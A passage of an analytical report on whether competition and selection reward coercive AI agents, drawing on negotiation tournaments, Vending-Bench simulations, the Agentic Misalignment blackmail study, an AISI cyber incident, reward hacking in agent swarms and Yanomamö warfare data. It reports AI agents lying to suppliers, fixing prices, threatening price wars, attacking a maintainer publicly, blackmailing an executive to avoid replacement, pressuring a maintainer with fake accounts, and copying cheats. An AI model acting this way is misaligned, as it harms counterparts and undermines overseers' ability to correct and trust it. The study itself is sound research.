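Warm agents gained more overall in all four negotiations, and the other side had a higher opinion of them. In three of the four, they gained less per deal but came out ahead because they made more deals. For example, an agent that earns 2,700 points per rental agreement but reaches agreement only 55 percent of the time would average 1,710 points if each failure earned 500. A warmer agent that earns 2,600 per agreement but reaches agreement 70 percent of the time would average 1,970.

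Dominance helped in fewer types of negotiation than summaries of the tournament suggest. It raised overall gains only for the chair, and gains within completed deals only for the chair and the job contract. Warmth and dominance together explained at most 1 percent of the variation in gains between negotiations. But such differences add up over hundreds of negotiations. In the rental contract, 50 points of warmth was worth slightly more than 208 points, the standard deviation between agents' averages.

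Dominance in this sense differs from aggression. A firm opening price is dominant but threatens nobody. The agent Therapist 2.0 scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth. Its instructions were to sympathize with the other side and use whatever it learned "to get every drop of value" from the deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that it did well both at reaching deals and at gaining from them.

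The agent closest to real hostility, The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its designer told it to lie, make personal attacks, and issue ultimatums or threats. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain anything. In one published exchange, it was selling a chair that it could otherwise return to a shop for $40. The buyer offered $125. The agent called a later offer laughable, held out for $140 and lost the sale, giving up a gain of $85. Because its instructions combined insults, lies and threats, its poor results can't be attributed to any one of them, and a version that threatened politely might have done better.

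The tournament made it easy to walk away, because the organizers told every agent that it could leave, and in the price negotiations each side had another place to buy or sell. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even when the other is cold or disrespectful. The agents also met only once in each role and had no memory of earlier meetings, so they couldn't benefit from a reputation for kindness or revenge. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to charm or offend.

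### What the designers did with their feedback

Between the two rounds, designers learned how their agents had performed relative to the others and could rewrite them. For the 157 participants who entered both rounds, their agents' average warmth fell and average dominance rose. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have led designers to put dominance ahead of warmth.

If so, the designers moved away from what had worked in the preliminary round, where warmth raised an agent's gains and dominance had no clear effect on them. People select agents based on what they believe works, and according to Walsh, many of these participants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. A designer can see from a rank that an agent did badly, but not why, so someone who already believes in toughness will read a low rank as a sign that the agent was too soft.

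A less worrying explanation is that the agents became better prepared and their instructions contained less about being nice. The final round was more complicated, and designers had to prepare agents for any role, so many may have added advice on opening offers and fallback options, which the scoring counted as dominance. The tournament can't separate the two explanations because it had only one round of revision and no comparison group without feedback.

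A company that automatically copied its highest-earning agents, as the retailer in the earlier example did with its purchasing agents, would not share the designers' prejudice. In conditions like these, it would probably end up with warm agents, but it might also end up with agents like Inject+Voss, which asked counterparts to list their successive offers, including their final one, and falsely assured them that it wouldn't see the list. Inject+Voss came second in gains, although it ranked near the bottom for the impression it left. Because it relied on deception, its success isn't evidence about threats, but it does show that an agent can gain by exploiting counterparts without using hostile language.

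### Insults as a bargaining tactic

Earlier experiments found that insults could sometimes help. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play three bargaining games against a standard copy of itself. They told one player either to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent, or to fake desperation and beg. They ran 80 games for each pairing.

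The most striking results came from a game in which two players split $100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Without special instructions, the second player almost never got more than half. An insulting version of that player got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that produced a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, nearly the same as without the insults, because some of its games ended with no agreement. If the games that reached agreement averaged $65, about a quarter of its games would have ended with nothing.

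Whether a company would keep the insulting agent depends on how it measures performance. The agent looks far superior if the company counts only wins and losses, but merely riskier if it counts money. Bianchi and colleagues report that insults did raise average payoffs in their other games, so the market would not always select against them. Begging also worked, and could raise payoffs by 20 percent, which suggests that the standard GPT-4 gave way to more than one kind of emotional pressure.

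None of these insults were outbursts. In one buying game, GPT-4 planned in its private reasoning to make a low first offer and then add an insult, to suit the character it had to play. Its message then mocked the seller's price and offered 10 units of the game's currency. GPT-4 had not been provoked and used the insult to bargain. A company that screens its agents for rude language will therefore remove some proactive aggression along with the reactive kind, but it will miss proactive aggression that isn't rude.

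### When the audience wants provocation

An agent that performs for an audience can gain by offending someone outside it, whereas a purchasing agent has to keep its counterpart willing to negotiate. The clearest commercial case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI deleted posts, restricted the chatbot for a time, and apologized four days later. It blamed instructions, active for about 16 hours, that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging.

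Like Microsoft with Bing, xAI described a model that mirrored its users, but xAI had asked for this behavior. It sold Grok partly on its willingness to offend, and drew back only when the posts went far beyond what it could defend. The pressure came from the press, from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and from governments, including a Turkish court that blocked some of Grok's content. Days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably prepared the contract earlier, so the announcement shows only that they did not consider the episode a reason to withdraw.

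El and Zou (2025) studied the effect of competing for an audience more systematically in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, let simulated audiences choose between competing versions, and trained the models on what won. In the results they highlight, models became more successful and behaved worse at the same time:

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in conduct |
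|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even though the models' instructions told them to stay truthful. Training picked up whatever won, and exaggeration won often enough to spread.

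The experiment is better evidence about dishonesty than about aggression, because false claims about a product are not threats and El and Zou did not count insults. Populist rhetoric comes closest to aggression, since it often sets an audience against an enemy, but it can do so calmly. The audiences were also language models playing people, and real customers may be harder to please with invented facts. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that market discipline improves behavior. The simulated audience rewarded misconduct that it didn't recognize or didn't mind, and punished only what put it off. Hostility toward outsiders may not put off the audiences of companies that sell attention.

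### The attack on a software maintainer

A case from February 2026 is harder to classify than any of the chatbot incidents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked up his past work on the project and published an article on its own blog that attacked him by name. It accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice against AI, and speculated that he felt threatened. Shambaugh described the episode in the essay *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

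The attack looks reactive on the first question of the behavioral test, since it followed a rejection, but proactive on the third. The agent gathered material, built an argument and chose a public place for it, which took more deliberation than any of Bing's insults. It did not hide the article, but an attack on someone's reputation works only in public, so this openness is weak evidence that the attack was reactive.

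The incident alone can't settle the question about payoff, which counts most. Damage to his reputation might have pushed Shambaugh to accept the code, or made other maintainers more cautious about refusing the agent. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to bully its way into the software, but it never explicitly offered to remove the article if the code was accepted. It later published an apology, which could have been a response to negative consequences for itself or simply to criticism. Reruns in which nobody could reverse the rejection would help show whether the article was retaliation or pressure. Until then, the fairest score on Cornell's scale is a 2 or a 3.

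The usual commercial pressures barely applied. Shambaugh was not a customer, so he had no subscription to cancel. The agent's operator was anonymous, so critics had no company to embarrass. The operator later came forward anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to write the article. But the file that defined the agent's personality contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right.

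Instructions like these appeal to operators because an agent that gives up after its first rejected contribution is not much use. An operator who wants persistence may copy such a file from someone whose agent gets a lot of work accepted. If the same lines also make attacks on reviewers more likely, the attacks would spread as a correlated response, at least until an operator noticed them. A filter for abusive language would be a poor safeguard, because the article was calm and argued its case in complete paragraphs.

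## Whether business competition rewards planned coercion

Planned coercion will spread among companies' AI agents only if it is profitable, and economists have studied when misconduct is profitable for companies themselves. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer examined five practices that people tend to blame on greed: child labor, bribery, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and commercial ventures by universities. He argued that competition often explains them better. An importer that bribes customs officers can undercut one that pays the full duty, and the honest importer must then start bribing or lose its customers.

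Threats against suppliers could spread in the same way. Suppose every shop in a town buys an item for $100 and sells it for $104. One shop's purchasing agent starts threatening suppliers and gets the item for $95, and the shop cuts its price to $99. A threat would add $5 to the profit on each sale at either price, but an owner who refuses to make one earns $4 a sale at the old price and loses $1 a sale at the new one.

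Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run. He thought people want more ethical conduct as they get richer, so competition can eventually improve conduct by raising incomes and therefore the demand for enforcement. This process takes decades, while companies can replace their AI agents in weeks.

His argument applies only to misconduct that lowers costs, and a threat that drives suppliers away or leads to a fine doesn't.

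### A simulated year of selling drinks

A series of simulations by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that evaluates AI agents, comes closest to testing whether coercion is profitable. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, more because of incompetence than scheming. Some forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

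Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which scores the agent by its bank balance after one simulated year. The agent starts with $500, looks for suppliers, bargains by email and answers complaints. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that this version added suppliers who try to exploit the agent. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance.

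Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, where they can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could report misconduct to management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

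Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent can't attract them by behaving well, and only the other agents can punish a threat. According to Shleifer's argument, conduct should be worst in conditions close to these.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the first 2026 model to attract wide attention for its conduct in the simulation. According to Claude World's summary of Andon's findings, the model got a 40 percent price cut from one supplier by falsely claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order. It also invented competing quotes, and at the end of the year it listed unpaid refunds among its winning strategies. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel. Futurism reported that its average balance when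 playing alone was just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The conduct described so far was deception or collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also lists coercion among the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, in the form of using supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices, alongside cartels and lies about refunds. An agent gains such leverage by becoming its rival's wholesaler. If the rival has dropped its other suppliers, the wholesaler can leave its machine empty overnight by cutting it off, which would leave the rival worse off than if the two had never traded. The wholesaler can then dictate prices because the rival fears that loss, even if nobody states the threat.

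Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, seemed to reverse the trend. Andon found none of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking and described the model's alignment as a step forward. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent.

But Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they left the agreed price. In one message it warned that it and an ally had far deeper reserves than a third seller, who "would bleed out first", and asked that seller to restore its prices. This is plainly coercion, since the message specifies a harm, a demand and a target. Andon considered Opus 4.8 the better-behaved model, and its post treats the threats as part of price-fixing.

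The threats were meant to keep prices high, although customers would welcome the threatened price cuts. Agents can't enforce a price-fixing agreement in court, and each of them gains by secretly charging a little less. The agreement may still hold if one seller can make the others fear a price war.

The model's reasons for declining misconduct also changed. Andon quotes the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejecting collusion because ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences, and it described one proposal as risky and probably against the rules. An agent that refuses for that reason is responding to payoffs, as proactive aggressors generally do, and may stop refusing once it learns that management never enforces the rules.

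### Fable 5 and what it was willing to do

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier conduct. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, reasoning that this would create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan was patient and unprovoked, so it fits proactive aggression better than almost anything in the chatbot incidents of 2023. But the quoted reasoning shows only an intention, and Fable 5 would coerce its rival only if it went on to use that control.

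Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement in the five Arena runs that Andon reported. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In business simulations outside the Arena, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of its messages.

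The agent often identified its own conduct as wrong. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it as market stabilization. NeuronFeed describes a case in which the agent refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a rival's price without an agreement is hard to distinguish from normal competition.

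However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculated that the model's limits may depend less on how much harm an act does than on how easily someone could detect it. Soft lies and quiet price coordination are harder to flag than outright fraud. If that is right, training has taught the model something like what the earlier payoff example showed about concealed threats.

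A simpler explanation is that insurance fraud is a familiar, clearly named crime, so safety training probably includes many examples of refusing it, while exaggerating a competitor's quote resembles ordinary haggling. An experiment could test the two explanations by keeping the act the same and changing only whether an auditor reads the agent's messages. Without the auditor, a model that responds to the risk of detection should behave worse, while one that reacts to familiar labels should behave about the same.

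Since the target of a threat can report it, an agent that avoids detectable acts might prefer to make a rival dependent on it rather than threaten it openly. Selling to the rival at low prices until it has no other supplier looks like generous trade until the agent exploits that dependence.

### Opus 5 and its broken truces

In July 2026 Andon ran six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six. It also invented supplier quotes, and it broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

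Breaking a truce breaks a promise and harms the rival who relied on it, but it is not coercion because it contains no demand. Opus 5 was not the only agent to betray its partners. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), Sol and its rivals all bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

Sellers broke their promises so often because undercutting by one cent was very profitable. Three sellers who all charge $2.15 earn 65 cents a bottle and share the customers, so each makes an average of about 22 cents for every drink sold at the location. A seller who charges $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle and gets almost all the customers, which nearly triples its profit until the others respond. Threatening a price war could protect the agreement only if the other sellers believed the threat and expected to lose more in the war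 than they would gain by undercutting.

TechFeed's summary of the round describes another tactic, in which Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts only if they charged the retail prices it set. The first offer is only hard bargaining, because a rival that refuses it is no worse off than before. The tactic becomes coercive if the rival comes to depend on the cheap stock and Opus 5 then threatens to withdraw it.

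### The models of autumn 2026

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs per model and four Arena games among the three. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and the other two models didn't collude either. All three lied to suppliers. Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

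In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then falsely told a second supplier that the first was charging $1.00, and the second matched that price, cutting the cost by about 26 percent. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from xAI, wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

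Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 never did, but both deceived suppliers. One form of misconduct can therefore disappear from a line of models while another stays. Threats could also persist, since a model that stops forming cartels may still be willing to pressure others.

The next table sorts the acts that Andon and the summaries of its work reported. "None reported" means only that nobody described such an act. Andon did not count threats systematically, so the coercion column is the least complete.

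| Model | Coercion | Deception | Collusion | Broken promises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Supply leverage to dictate a rival's prices | False quotes, lies about refunds | Price cartels | False promise of exclusive custom (Opus 4.6) | About $8,000 (Opus 4.6) and $10,937 (Opus 4.7) alone |
| Opus 4.8 | Threats of a price war | None found | Price-fixing, dividing up markets | None reported | Well below Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
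| Fable 5 | Plan to make a rival dependent on its supply | False quote | Started every cartel in five Arena runs | None reported | Below Opus 4.7 alone; last of three in the Arena |
| Opus 5 | Discounts tied to retail prices (borderline) | False quotes | Cartels in all six Arena games | 11 truces | $11,182 alone; close second of three in the Arena |
| GPT-6 Astra | None reported | None | None reported | None reported | $15,515 alone |
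| Opus 5.5 | None reported | False price histories | None | Denied agreed terms | $9,235 alone; second of three in the Arena |
| GPT-6 Sol | None reported | Lies to suppliers | None | Sold stock it had promised to withdraw | $14,428 alone; first of three in the Arena |
| Grok 4.7 | None reported | Lies to suppliers and rivals | None | None reported | $10,537 alone; third of three in the Arena |

### Whether coercion won

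The most clearly coercive agents did not finish first in the Arena rounds that Andon described. Opus 4.8 threatened price wars and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5 planned to control a rival's supply and came last. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while quoting only real prices and refunding every customer, though it also joined cartels. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, has the highest solo score.

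These results don't establish that coercion loses money, because the models differ in far more than their willingness to threaten. Opus 4.8 had several weaknesses unrelated to ethics. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supposed membership. It often left its machine mostly empty. It charged more than its competitors for a Coke and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

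Andon attributes some of this to memory. Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to summarize and discard old material more than twice as often. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. According to a comment in Backlist, a digest of links, Anthropic's report on the model also listed poor resistance to hostile agents as a weakness.

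The difference in supplier prices is harder to separate from honesty than the other items on the list. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, which Andon counts as a difference in negotiating skill. But Opus 4.7 also invented quotes, and invented quotes lowered prices when other models used them. Opus 4.8 may therefore have lost some of the money because it was honest. That would be evidence that the simulation rewards deception, but it wouldn't show whether the simulation rewards coercion.

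Solo runs have no rivals, so their scores can't show whether coercing rivals is profitable. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when each played alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain the difference. A reader who saw only the two models' balances and the change in their conduct could easily conclude otherwise.

In the July round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, which evidently did not ruin it, but it did not win. Refusing refunds added little to its balance. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, so Opus 5 spent about $108 less per game than Sol, or 1.5 percent of Opus 5's final balance.

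Chance could also explain small gaps between models. On the September leaderboard, Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by only $245, while the top models' five-run averages had margins of error of roughly $1,000 to $2,100.

A better experiment would have the same model play the Arena with and without software that deletes every threat from its messages before they reach a rival. If the balance varies by about $1,200 from run to run, researchers would need about 90 runs of each setup to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $500 difference. GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 per solo run, so 180 runs at that price would cost about $19,000. Nobody appears to have done this for coercion. Until someone does, we won't know how much agents gain from coercion, though the Arena can show that some choose it when nobody forbids it.

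Deception may also substitute for coercion. An agent that can get a quarter off the price of a soda with an invented quote has little need to threaten anyone, and a supplier who believes the quote has nothing to report. Smith and colleagues found that deception influenced other agents more than coercion did. Selection for low costs might therefore favor deception first, and coercion mainly where lies fail, for example with suppliers who check the quotes they receive.

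### Knowing that it is a simulation

Many of the models realized that no real people were at risk. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work, and a model may similarly treat the Arena as a game in which ruthless play is expected. The instruction to do whatever it takes makes it easier to see the Arena that way.

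Awareness of the test can also make a model less effective. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon's results with Claude Fable 5.2, describes an agent that recognized the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The agent took customers' complaints for test questions and suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth. Its low score therefore doesn't show that its conduct, good or bad, was unprofitable.

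Tests with real money avoid part of this problem. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the email providers blocked it, then invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them until one recipient complained publicly. After 72 hours, the seven agents had earned nothing.

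Those agents met resistance that the Arena lacks, from email providers and from a victim who warned others. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have paid them. The agents deceived and bothered people but didn't threaten them, since an invoice for imaginary work is a threat only if not paying would lead to harm. An agent that did threaten strangers would face the same resistance, and the police might get involved.

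Stricter rules produced different behavior but no more profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports on a later Andon test in which three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but it sold nothing and spent little. An owner who copied the agent with the best financial result would have copied one that barely traded. Selection can favor coercion only once agents are good enough at business for a lower cost to matter.

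### Blackmail without a market

The best-known experiments on coercion by AI agents involve no competition between agents. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model had a business goal and control of an email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In some versions, as Willison notes, the model's stated goal was to serve American interests, and its replacement would be less committed to its values.

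Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the executive's secret as leverage. An agent that finds a secret in its files and offers silence in exchange for a concession is using planned coercion.

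The experiments also had a control version with neither a planned replacement nor a conflict between the company's goals and the model's. The models still had the information about the affair, but none of them used it. This fits proactive aggression but doesn't prove it, because the control removed both the provocation and the gain. A version in which the executive could no longer stop the replacement would keep the provocation but remove the gain. A model that still sent the threat would be retaliating or acting out of habit.

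Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The secret, the deadline and the email account all appear close together, and the setup discourages every milder response, so a capable model may conclude that blackmail is how the story is supposed to continue. Boudry's objection that such models are continuing a familiar plot is especially strong here. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and knew of no such case in real use. They asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the situation was real. It committed blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test.

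That difference counts against the view that models misbehave only because they think nothing is at stake. It could also have a less worrying cause. A model that has already begun to reason toward blackmail may be less likely to remark that the scene looks staged.

When Lynch and colleagues explicitly told the models not to use personal information as leverage, blackmail became less common but did not stop. TechRepublic describes a similar result from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A business can therefore reduce coercion easily by adding such an instruction, but one that profits from coercion can just as easily leave it out.

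These experiments show that models can produce a working threat without anyone asking for one, and that they differ in how often they do, which gives selection some variation to act on. The experiments do not show whether an owner would keep a model that made threats. The blackmail victim was an executive of the company that ran the agent, the kind of person most likely to have it switched off, whereas a supplier would not have that power.

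### Pressure on a real maintainer

In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards off. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm.

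Fake accounts are deception, because they make one agent look like several people. They are also coercion to the extent that they make it harder to refuse, and a volunteer who faces a crowd of impatient users may well give in to end the complaints. The behavior needed several steps and a false identity for each account, so it was planned. Mythos 5 hid where the pressure came from, unlike the agent that attacked the maintainer of Matplotlib, which publicly sought credit for its pressure.

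The institute later replayed the scenario with changes. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the institute asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered that it would be. These results weaken the argument that agents in the Arena behave badly only because they recognize their rivals and customers as fictional, although a cyberattack exercise with the model's safeguards off is a very different setting from a shop.

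Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint could come from better values, suspicion, or both. Anthropic examined the case in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's reaction is also a form of selection, because the company has a reason to train later models against behavior that embarrassed it in public. It had this reason only because the institute was watching and published what it found.

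### How misconduct spreads between agents

Agents can also copy each other while they work, so a behavior can spread without an owner comparing profits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. He registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

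Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it. Seeing the cheat rejected made little difference, and agents that had picked up the habit carried it into new tasks. Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These results concern agents copying cheats on tasks, not aggression, and a model that readily copies a shortcut might be less likely to copy a threat. But copying can spread behavior much faster than selection by profit, because an agent that learns from its neighbors can change after a single message.

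The weak effect of rejection is also a problem for companies that rely on punishing bad conduct. Vaid's agents copied cheats that had already failed, perhaps because they saw an option they had not considered or concluded that such behavior was normal in their team. If threats spread the same way, a company would have to keep both failed and successful threats out of its agents' shared records.

Vaid's design could test this directly. One agent in a network would threaten a supplier to get a lower price. Some of its neighbors would see the threat succeed and others would see it backfire, and each neighbor would then negotiate with a different supplier. If both groups made threats equally often, they would be copying the threat regardless of its result. If only the neighbors that saw it succeed made threats, they would be copying it because it was profitable.

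## What military selection rewards

A company can reward threats without noticing, but an armed force buys weapons to threaten and kill. This section covers which kinds of violence an armed force keeps and which it tries to remove. The oldest evidence on what war rewards comes from anthropologists' counts of the wives and children of men who fought.

### Whether warriors left more children

The Yanomamö garden and hunt in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil. Chagnon's *Life histories, blood revenge, and warfare in a tribal population* (1988) reported that 44 percent of men aged about 25 or older had taken part in a killing, and that men who had killed had more wives and children than men who had not. They had more than twice as many wives and three times as many children, according to the blog Singing to the Plants (2009).

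Critics think these figures exaggerate the benefit. Chagnon counted men as killers if they had gone through a purification ritual, but a man might also undergo it after shooting an arrow into a dead enemy or claiming to have killed by sorcery. Chagnon also left out children whose fathers were dead, so a man who died young in a revenge raid did not lower the killers' average. In *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, Ferguson (2015) denies that killers had three times as many children as other men of the same age, and argues that the data show no reproductive advantage. Older men have had more time both to kill and to have children.

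Ferguson also objected that many killers were headmen, who usually have more wives. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* answers that 12 of the 13 headmen in the sample had killed, so killing may have been how they became headmen. If so, excluding them from the comparison would hide part of the benefit of killing. Chagnon's reply to Ferguson was more cautious than the threefold figure suggests. He wrote that being excessively prone to lethal violence might not be an advantage, but that men who killed "with some moderation" seemed to do better than men who never did. Most killers were moderate in this sense. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that 60 percent of the 137 killers had taken part in only one death, while one man had taken part in 16.

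Among the Waorani of Ecuador, who were even more violent, the most active warriors did worse. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (Beckerman et al., 2009) reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 men, living and dead, and ranked them by how many raids they had joined. According to Penn State University's account of the study, *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), the more aggressive men had no more wives or children than other men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that successful Yanomamö warriors could marry and raise families during peaceful intervals in their wars. The Waorani had no such intervals and usually aimed to eliminate the other side.

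Waorani raids also mixed the two kinds of aggression. In *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, Boster, Yost and Peeke describe how men worked themselves into a killing rage, recruited companions, made spears, traveled to the victims' longhouse and attacked at night. The researchers found no clear record of one Waorani killing another in cold blood. They argue that a display of rage may deter a first attack, but that once the killing starts, rage traps both sides in a cycle of revenge. The feuds ended only when conversion to Christianity gave people a believable way to show that they would stop killing.

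Glowacki and Wrangham's *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* comes closest to separating low-risk planned violence from open fighting. They studied 120 men among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. In a stealth raid, 4 to 25 men try to steal livestock undetected, and few of them die. A battle raid can involve hundreds of men who rely on force, and attackers are killed more often.

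| Nyangatom men | Measure of fighting | Wives and children |
|---|---|---|
| 91 younger men | Stealth raids over three years | No clear difference |
| 29 elders | Whether other elders remembered them as prolific raiders (11 were) | More of both |
| The same elders | Whether they had led battle raids (9 had) | No clear difference |

The delay has an economic explanation. A Nyangatom groom's family must give more than 30 cattle for a marriage, but a young raider usually has to hand over the livestock he captures. In 67 percent of 36 sampled raids, all the livestock went to the raider's father's male relatives. Years later, he can claim some of their animals in return and use them to marry again.

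These results fit the idea that war rewards planned, low-risk attacks more than open fighting, but they don't establish it. Elders identified the prolific raiders without fully separating the two kinds of raid, and the study could include only raiders who had survived to old age. Battle leaders tended to have more wives, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference. Traditions of Conflict says that men who joined battle raids gained nothing, but the study tested only battle leaders.

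The comparison shows that the benefit of fighting depends on how soon the enemy takes revenge and who receives the spoils. Selection among military AI systems should vary in the same way, since a system that wins a battle spreads only if the people who buy or copy such systems credit it with the victory.

### War and violence within groups

Cross-cultural studies consistently find more violence between individuals in societies that fight more wars. Wrangham therefore doubts that war makes people gentler with their own side, as cultural group selection might suggest. Male chimpanzees also compete violently within their communities, and they have the deadliest known intergroup conflict of any nonhuman primate. One study of 15 monkey species found no relationship between conflict with other groups and how much males groomed each other, but a positive relationship among females.

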